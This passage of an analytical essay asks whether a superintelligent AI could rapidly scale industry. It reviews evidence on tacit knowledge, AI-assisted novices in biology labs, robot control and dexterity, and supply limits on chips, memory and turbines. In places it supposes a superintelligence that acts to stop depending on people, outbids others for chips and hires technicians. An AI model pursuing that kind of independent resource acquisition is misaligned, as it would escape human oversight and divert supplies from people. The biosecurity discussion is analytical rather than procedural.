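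Newer models also score well above the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. A random guess would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Experts got 21.1 per cent of the questions right. The company's model, Beam, got 52 per cent, and the best model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, got 56.4 per cent. The comparison covered only open models, which anyone can download, and left out the leading closed ones.

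OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a test aimed more directly at tacit knowledge. A person could answer its questions only after tracking down a paper's authors, knowing people in the field or trying the procedure. The questions are unpublished, so models could not have memorised the answers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored higher than a PhD expert at the 80th percentile (63 per cent), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80 per cent).

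The results are impressive, but a written test can only cover knowledge that someone has written down. The models may have found the answers in scattered text or inferred them from general biology. Neither approach would help much with a fact about a particular machine that only people on site know.

### Studying records of people at work

Experts' actions are evidence of what they know, even when they explain it badly. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could recover this knowledge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of 320 online exchanges in which a primary-school pupil had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's. The model used these to write guidance on how experts respond. Earlier researchers had produced their own guidance by interviewing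 four expert tutors.

Cho and colleagues then asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to other pupils' mistakes, with about 90 in each group. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The guidance from interviews reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and the guidance from the exchanges removed it. When the model wrote guidance without seeing the exchanges, the gap was 0.48 points, so the improvement seems to have come from the record of what experts did.

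An AI model scored the replies. Most of the advantage of replies based on model-written guidance over those based on interview guidance was in how caring they sounded, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The model-written guidance made encouragement a separate step, while the interview guidance listed it as one option among many. Any of the four tutors could have said that encouragement matters, so the model that wrote the guidance had recovered relational knowledge that the experts did not think to stress.

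Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the same kind of transfer in a real workplace. Their data covered 5,172 customer-support agents for a large software company, about 1,300 of whom received an AI assistant, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The assistant used a version of GPT-3 and had learned from successful agents' conversations. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not.

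The assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with access to it who had been in the job for two months did as well as agents without access who had been in the job for more than six months. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

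The novices seem to have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. When the software broke down, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Their writing also became more like that of the skilled agents. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but a later experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), did. Agents with an assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings from customers.

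Most of the knowledge the assistant spread was probably relational, such as which question to ask about a certain fault. But knowing how to address an annoyed customer looks more like collective knowledge, which Collins and Thorne think language models cannot currently acquire. They argue, as summarised in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), that the models seem to have progressed because people have put more of their conversation into writing, so the intelligence is still people's. Even if that is right, the suggestions seem to have worked, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often.

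The assistant could learn only what the records contained, so it sometimes had no suggestion for a topic with too few past examples. The best agents also began to follow its advice, although this made their work slightly worse. As a result, they may leave fewer original solutions for later versions to learn from. A superintelligence that took over a job this way would eventually have to find new solutions itself.

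Companies are starting to collect such records on purpose. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) gives the example of Meta, which records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI systems to do office tasks. It also describes how a worker's correction can outlast the worker's job. The company logs the correction, turns it into a training example, and uses it to adjust an AI assistant, and the improvement carries over to the assistant's successor. If TSMC's fabs had such systems when Lee's workers vanished, some of the workers' know-how would survive, but other AI systems would still need access to it.

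Chat agents work in text, but much of a technician's work leaves a less complete record. A camera could have recorded the bare hands that unbalanced Iran's centrifuges. It could also have shown the Russian physicist running a thread behind his ear, but not how much grease the thread picked up. Fab equipment already logs its settings and measurements, which cover a lot of local knowledge. Film captures only part of a somatic skill because it shows the worker's movements but not the pressure the worker feels, so a robot may need other training data to learn the skill. Recording people also cannot reveal something that nobody did deliberately, such as adding the impurity in Fogbank.

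### Practising the job

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, receives a score for the result and adjusts itself to repeat what scored well. Because nobody has to describe or demonstrate the skill, the system can learn relational knowledge that people keep secret and discover useful tricks that no human has found. With a suitable body, a machine could also develop its own equivalent of somatic skill. Collective knowledge is harder to learn this way, because the score has to come from how people react.

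Learning through practice in a factory can require making a lot of product. Suppose a new setting would raise a fab's yield from 60 to 61 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, engineers would need about 37,500 chips made with each setting, assuming that chips fail independently. At 400 chips to a wafer, that is about 94 wafers per setting. A large fab makes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so an AI system installed in one could run many such comparisons during normal production.

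If the workers vanished, as in Lee's scenario, the fab would stop and an AI system would have no ongoing production to learn from. It might need far fewer chips to notice improvements, since going from no working chips to a few is easy to see. But it would have to wait for each batch, and several faults could ruin the same chips. Cotra's first reply, about training AI systems while the industry is running, is therefore stronger than her second. She expects future systems to learn quickly from few trials but offers no evidence from a factory.

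### Asking workers and coaching them

The quickest way to learn about a machine that runs poorly after cleaning is to ask its technician. An AI system could interview everyone in a plant and compare their answers. If two technicians did the same job differently, it could ask each why. Some leading Japanese companies have begun pilot projects that use AI to draw out and pass on workplace know-how, according to *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026).

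An AI system can acquire relational knowledge by interviewing people, provided that they cooperate. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research showing that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect an employer to use it against them. The scientists who built the first TEA lasers also withheld information from their competitors. A technician who expects the system to replace him has a good reason to keep quiet, unless its owner pays him enough or promises to keep him on.

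An AI system that coaches a person can use that person's somatic knowledge without acquiring it. The system gives advice and the person does the work, using skills they already have or learn along the way. The person can also contribute some collective knowledge, because they belong to a workplace and a society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can now help people solve practical problems over live video and audio, and can supply some of the expertise that usually comes from working in a laboratory.

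### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

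The participants worked on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no technical instructions, and assessors did not know which group each sample came from. Success meant completing three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

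The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, which suggests that AI gave a modest benefit. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier on average. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the possibility that AI made success less likely, and the estimate deserves less weight because the calculation was chosen after the results were in.

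A lack of tacit knowledge does not seem to have been the AI group's main obstacle. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so videos may have replaced some of what a mentor would have shown them. The AI models did badly at a DNA assembly task, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. These were mistakes in explicit knowledge, which better models could correct without lab experience.

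### Why test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 with technical backgrounds worked on longer problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The 4.16 is not directly comparable to the 1.4, which measures success in an experiment rather than accuracy on questions. Still, the age of the models cannot explain the large difference, because both studies used models from the same period.

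An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. A beginner at a lab bench may not see that anything is wrong until the experiment has failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners also struggle to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question.

People often got less help from the models than the models could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have given people the models' full benefit.

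In a long experiment, as in chipmaking, one bad step can ruin the whole product, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark. A beginner who gets each of 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time gets all 20 right in 36 per cent of attempts.

A superintelligence could avoid some of these problems. It could watch through a camera, decide what to ask, and stop the person before a mistake. It could also learn more from each failure. But it would still rely on a person to carry out every step, and it could miss a condition that neither the camera nor the person had noticed.

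Hong and colleagues' results apply to AI models from mid-2025. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trial is still useful evidence that high scores on written tests do not guarantee success in the lab, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the gap between test scores and lab performance would be with later models.

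### The dispute in biology

Biosecurity researchers disagree about tacit knowledge because it may help stop people from making biological weapons. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think language models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. An 80,000 Hours interview about AI and biological weapons has a section titled "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

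Others think this underestimates what experience involves. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that trained laboratory workers notice small signs of contamination that a beginner would miss, and that someone in an improvised laboratory might fail for weeks without learning why. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs objects that a written procedure has to be adapted to each place because the water, equipment, materials and skills differ, and that people who expect AI instructions to remove the barrier have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly.

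The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of knowledge. Test scores are good evidence that AI can supply relational knowledge about standard methods, but the sceptics' examples mostly concern trained perception and local conditions, which those tests barely measure. An AI system can sometimes get this knowledge too, by asking someone to measure the water or point a camera at a sample, but it first has to suspect that the water or the sample is the problem.

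Hong and colleagues' trial does not clearly support either side. AI did not remove the difficulty in 2025, but five people completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks, so a real project would have been harder.

The biosecurity dispute is mainly about what beginners could do, perhaps in secret. A superintelligence with money could hire trained technicians and buy good equipment, so the evidence on beginners probably understates how fast it could work in biology. Trial and error is slower in chipmaking. Participants in the trial could repeat a failed task as often as eight weeks allowed, but a chip plant might need that long for a single batch.

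## Can robots do the physical work?

An AI system that had learned a fab technician's job would still need a way to do the physical work. People could do it for the system, but an industrial explosion would need robots that can mine, build, assemble and repair. Today's robots mostly do the repetitive parts of that work. Roboticists and forecasters disagree about whether better software alone would change this or whether robots also need better hands, sensors and motors. A superintelligence could probably write better control software quickly and copy it to every robot at once. If robots also need better hardware, someone has to design, test and manufacture it before they can do the rest of the work.

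### How robots learn to move

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, so each part has to be in the right place every time. The newer approach is to train a neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model.

Most of these models learn from demonstrations. An operator moves one robot arm by hand while a second arm copies it, or steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. The operator repeats a short task many times, and the network learns to imitate the recordings. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for such models, for which four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks on real robots. The 1,800 recordings came to 17.9 hours, or about 36 seconds each.

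Simulated data are easier to produce, because a computer can run many virtual robots at once and can generate some demonstrations by combining existing skills such as grasping and placing. Simulation also suits reinforcement learning, since a virtual robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. But simulators do not fully reproduce what happens when objects touch, or the errors of real motors and cameras, so a robot that does well in simulation may fail in the real world.

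Robot data are scarce compared with text because people wrote text for their own purposes and AI companies could collect it afterwards, while hardly anyone recorded the movements and forces of manual work. *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists a model from Xiaomi that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Large language models train on more than a trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 million hours to read that many. The comparison is rough because an hour of movement is not equivalent to an hour of reading. The gap could shrink quickly, since a thousand robots each working 100 hours a week would record another 100,000 hours in that time.

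### The case that control is the limit

When a robot fails at a job, having a person operate it can show whether its body or its control is at fault. If a skilled operator can do the job through the machine, the body is good enough for that job. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) relies on this kind of evidence. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked vision and intelligence.

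Binder considers robot hands good enough too. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, just two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The hook has no sense of touch, though its wearer can feel some of the force through the cable. Robots would not need to grip human tools, because a builder could mount the tools directly on their arms.

His conclusion depends on AI first becoming able to do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that such a system would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to run machinery. In her discussion with Lee, Ajeya Cotra also leans towards control as the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. She is less sure about hands, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million.

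Remote operation shows that machines can do some skilled work, but it is weaker evidence about speed and cost. As Binder says, it was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so it does not show that machines can do most jobs at a useful pace.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They let OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control two simulated arms on RoboDojo's 42 tasks, without training it for the job. At each turn the model received images from three cameras and the positions of the arms, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software worked out how to move the joints.

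Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 attempts, which put it ahead of all 40 purpose-built models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 per cent of attempts with the same arms and software. The table compares the success rates of Astra and DM0.5, the best of the purpose-built models.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task in changed surroundings | 30.5 | 11.0 |
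| New kinds of instruction | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Remembering what happened earlier | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precise movement | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Compared with DM0.5, Astra did best on tasks that required understanding an unfamiliar instruction and worst on those that required accurate movement. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59 per cent of attempts. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one. Astra had a written description of each task that the purpose-built models lacked, so the comparison somewhat favours it. When Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on real robots, they stopped the official test because its unsafe actions had damaged hardware.

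RoboDojo's designers had already used operators or planning software to complete 34 of the 42 tasks, 100 times each, with the same virtual arms. So the arms could do at least those tasks, and most of the failures came from poor control. The large gap between the two OpenAI models also suggests that progress in general AI can improve control quickly. The tests provide much less evidence about jobs that need a delicate touch, because the designers chose tasks that simple grippers can do.

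Other tests confirm that robots do much better on tasks they have practised. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a real robot succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on six trained tasks after testers changed the lighting, the background and the positions of objects. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), none of the five models tested on unfamiliar tasks exceeded 30 per cent on any of them. Success fell below 20 per cent when something covered or partly hid the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. The models had different designs but shared training data and failed in similar ways, so the researchers suspect the data is the cause. If they are right, better data could improve control without any change to the robots.

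### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks today's humanoids lack the sense of touch that dexterity requires. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip.

 

A film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden shows what those receptors do. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Most robots have much simpler hands, usually still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

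Brooks objects mainly to the way companies train robots. Computers learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge collections of data, but engineers had long known how to record sound, pictures and language in a form that people could use later. They have no comparable way to record touch. Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they do tasks such as folding shirts, and the robot maker Figure also uses first-person video. These videos show where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of a humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

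Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But he identifies a real gap in the data, which makes it harder to separate the limits of robots' bodies from the limits of the software that controls them. A hand without touch sensors works less well and also gives the software no touch data to learn from. Researchers have started to collect this data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attaches a robot hand to a glove so that the wearer's fingers move the robot's, and sensors in the robot hand record what it touches.

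The woman in the film did light the match, however. A robot that took four times as long as a person on every task but worked all 168 hours of the week would get slightly more done than a person working 40 hours. Extra time does not help with some jobs, such as Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and picking out one object by feel. A superintelligence could avoid many such jobs by redesigning products and workplaces so that robots can see what they are handling.

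Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near, and advises people to stay three metres away. The robots use powerful motors to keep their balance, and their metal legs can swing out suddenly when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. The danger is a serious obstacle to using such robots in homes and hospitals, but matters much less in a factory without people, where wheels may work better than legs.

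### Batteries, wear and repair

Timothy B. Lee shares the doubts about robot hands but gives at least as much weight to durability. In his discussion with Cotra, he contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Battery life is the easier problem to solve in factory work, because a robot that stays at one station can run from a cable.

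Wear has a large effect on cost. If a robot costs P dollars and works for L hours before it wears out, and repairs and power cost m dollars an hour, each hour of work costs

c = P/L + m.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it worked 1,000 hours at human speed, almost without a break. At that pace, the robot's price alone would come to $179 per hour of work if it lasted only one week, or about 70 cents if it lasted five years.

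Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. A $1,000 repair each week would add about $6 to the cost of an hour's work, and the robot could still be much cheaper than a human worker. At $6,000 a repair, the added cost would be about $36 an hour, and the human would be cheaper. A superintelligence might design a better elbow, but proving that it lasts would take long tests, as with a turbine blade.

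Lee expects slow progress partly because of his reporting on Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. He saw them working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough. He does not know exactly why, but suspects a combination of reliability work, maintenance labour and thin profit margins.

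His other example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Waymo now has a working system, but it still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulatory approval.

The Waymo case supports Cotra's view of what caused the delay, because human drivers could already operate the cars, which lacked good enough software to drive themselves. It also supports Lee's view of how long the last improvements can take. A superintelligence might write the software much faster, and it would not need to make a profit on each job, but it would still have to build the vehicles and keep them running.

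### Robots at work in 2026

Output of humanoid robots is growing fast, though counts differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, but includes only robots taller than 140 cm and intended for professional use. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that manufacturers made more than 20,000 that year, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. For the first half of 2026, Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) reports shipments of over 22,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

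Only about 10 per cent of the humanoid robots made in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly small trials, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*. Research institutions and AI companies bought many of the others, and some went into entertainment. Carmakers appear to be testing no more than a few dozen each. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* cites an industry federation's description of "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per company. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

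The American company Agility Robotics, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, has had to publish its accounts, which Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) summarises. In the first half of the year, Agility earned $174,362 and sold no robots. It had three robots at its main customer's site. It also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the order came from a related company and was for delivery in 2027.

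That order works out to $300,000 per robot, though the price may cover more than the machine. At the low end of the market, Binder lists the child-sized Unitree G1 at about $13,500 and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. A low price does little for a factory if the robot cannot do the job, and the cheapest models sell largely for research and display.

Robot makers claim better results in factories. AGIBOT (2026), a Shanghai company, says its robots do one assembly job at a car-parts plant in as little as 12.97 seconds, with a success rate above 99 per cent. A robot working at that speed would fail about once every 22 minutes at a 99 per cent success rate, and about once every 36 hours at 99.99 per cent.

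There is little public data on how long robots run between failures. Kommersant's *IFR* reports Figure's claim that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. In Figure's 11-month trial at a BMW plant, the robots worked only 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. Binder's example requires 1,000 hours of work in six weeks. The trial doesn't show whether the robots could keep up that pace, since BMW may have chosen to run them for only part of each day.

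### The last 1 per cent

Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with people. For most tasks, a simpler robot that is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair can already do 90 per cent of the work if somebody puts a box of parts beside it. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand the whole system. In *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*, the International Federation of Robotics likewise notes that conventional robots excel at fast, precise, repetitive work, and it expects no mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

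Automating the last 1 per cent of the work can save very little. If a machine needs a person for 1 per cent of the time, and that person earns $30 an hour, the labour costs 30 cents per machine-hour. One worker could in principle look after 100 machines, so a company has little reason to spend millions on replacing that worker. Sharing a worker is only practical if the machines are close together and don't all need help at once. At a remote mine with three machines, the company might have to pay someone to be there all day, which makes full automation more attractive.

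A superintelligence might pay for full automation even if it saved no money, because it wanted to stop depending on people or there were too few people for the machines it planned to build. Lee's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of what companies will do than as a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, such as by fitting bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would also count progress by specialised machines, as long as people were doing fewer of the tasks that keep AI systems running.

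Judging by shipments alone, the rise Lee describes may already have begun. But a robot bought for a laboratory or a boxing display does not replace a worker, so better tests are how many humanoids are doing paid work and how many people are needed to keep them running. The number at work was probably still in the low thousands by late 2026, according to an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, cited by Nexithon Technologies.

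## How long does it take to build chip plants, power supply and data centres?

To multiply, AI systems need more chips, electricity and data centres, whether people or robots do the work. Engineers measure data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with a chip analyst, lists what it would take to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors. TSMC would have to make about 55,000 wafers with its 3-nanometre process and 6,000 with an older one, and memory makers would have to supply about 170,000 more. Printing the circuits would take around two million passes through extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which would occupy three and a half of them, presumably for a year.

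About 300 EUV machines were in use in early 2026, enough to print the chips for roughly 85 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made nothing else. In practice the machines also make other chips, and many are in fabs set up for other processes. But a superintelligence that wanted only one more gigawatt could outbid other customers for chips from existing lines, leaving phone makers or other data centres without them. It would need new chip-making capacity only if it wanted more than other customers would give up.

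### One chip takes three months

Making a chip takes more than 1,000 steps and about three months, according to *Lessons From 30 Years In The Trenches*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from PDF Solutions, which sells software to fabs. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes chip design as primarily an intellectual task and fabrication as primarily a physical one, so faster thinking would save much more time on design than on fabrication.

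Chemistry accounts for part of the wait, since each layer has to be in place before the next goes on top. Wafers also spend time queuing for machines. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait is

W = s × u/(1 − u),

where s is the average time the machine spends on a wafer. If the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, a wafer waits nine times as long as its processing takes. If the machine is busy half the time, the wait and the processing take equally long. Fabs schedule their work much better than this, but they face the same choice. Their machines are so expensive that they keep them busy and let the wafers wait. They already allow a few urgent batches, known as hot lots, to jump the queue. An owner in a great hurry could run the whole fab half empty, and would get the first chips sooner but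 fewer of them.

### Fabs and the machines inside them

SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, telling analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, then one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was answering questions about Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk had recently proposed, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk wants a test chip by May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, about two and a half years after he announced the project. Musk admits the schedule is very uncertain.

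TSMC sometimes plans to build faster than Wei's figures suggest. In October 2026 it said it would build another 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan and start volume production in the first half of 2028, at most about 20 months later, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC may have prepared the site earlier, it already runs this process nearby, and volume production begins well before a fab reaches full output. Still, the plan suggests that two to three years is a normal pace, which an experienced company can beat.

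A fab still needs months of work after its building is finished. By October 2026 TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab and was installing the machines, but it did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. During the ramp-up that follows, engineers find out why chips fail. A mistake early in the process may not show until the chip is finished, so if they had to wait about three months for each batch before trying the next change, Wei's one to two years would give them only four to eight attempts. A superintelligence that learned as much from two batches could finish in six months, but not in six weeks.

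TSMC has also limited its expansion by choice. Wei says in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* that the company historically added no capacity to a process after reaching its target. Demand for AI chips has changed that. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, instead of its usual four or five. A fab costs $15–20 billion, and an owner who overestimates demand may never earn that back. TSMC therefore sends teams to the United States to check that cloud companies will have buildings and power ready for the chips.

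All the new fabs need lithography machines. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to add 30 per cent to that capacity in 2027 and is looking into another 30 per cent in 2028. It can do both without building new cleanrooms, according to Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026). If ASML achieves both increases and no machines are retired, the number in use will nearly double between early 2026 and the end of 2028. By October 2026, ASML had concluded that this would not meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It was taking orders for 2028, and some customers were asking about 2030.

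Fabs can also get more out of the machines they have. ASML sells upgrades for installed machines, which add capacity considerably faster than a new machine or fab would. Kandek's figures give a rough idea of how much more fabs might get. The current model can process up to 230 wafers an hour, so one machine running nonstop all year could make the two million passes on its own. The estimate of three and a half machines allows for downtime and for layers that need a longer exposure, though it is second-hand and may not be very accurate. A superintelligence could reduce downtime by predicting faults. It might also invent a light-sensitive coating that needs less exposure, but chemists would have to make and test it.

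### Memory and packaging

The memory for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes nearly three times as many wafers as the processors do, and it is already in short supply. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips to move data faster. The Korean company SK Hynix had 58 per cent of this market in early 2026. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030 (Reuters, *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*, Channel NewsAsia, 2026). He had said in July that the shortage would be at its worst in 2027 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*).

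New memory plants would end the shortage, but they are slow to build. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, says getting more wafers will take "at least four to five years" and expects a supply shortfall of more than 20 per cent through 2030 (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026). Even a plant that only stacks and packages memory takes about three years. SK Hynix broke ground on one in Indiana in August 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*). It plans to open the cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and reach volume production a year later.

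SK Hynix gains from these warnings, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that such contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The forecast also depends on how fast AI companies keep buying, which the memory makers cannot know. The construction dates are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the capacity companies are only now starting to build will not be ready until 2029 or later.

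Another plant then has to mount the processors and memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC has expanded capacity for its method, called CoWoS, every year, but NOWnews reports that demand still exceeds supply. So a customer with enough processors and memory might still have to wait for a plant to mount them.

### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Many companies building data centres want gas turbines, because a gas plant can run day and night. GE Vernova, one of the three big makers, had 62 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By the middle of 2026 it had 116 gigawatts, with deliveries scheduled into 2031, according to Jaffe (2026). It shipped 3 gigawatts that quarter and signed up another 20. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi 35.

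If a maker has a backlog of B gigawatts and produces R gigawatts a year, a new customer at the back of the queue waits for about

T = B/R

years. At its mid-2026 rate of 12 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would need almost ten years to work through 116. Utility Dive's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025) says the company expects to make 24 gigawatts a year in 2028, which would cut the wait to about five years and fits the delivery date of 2031. Part of the backlog consists of reservations that customers have not yet turned into firm orders, so the queue could get shorter if some of them drop out.

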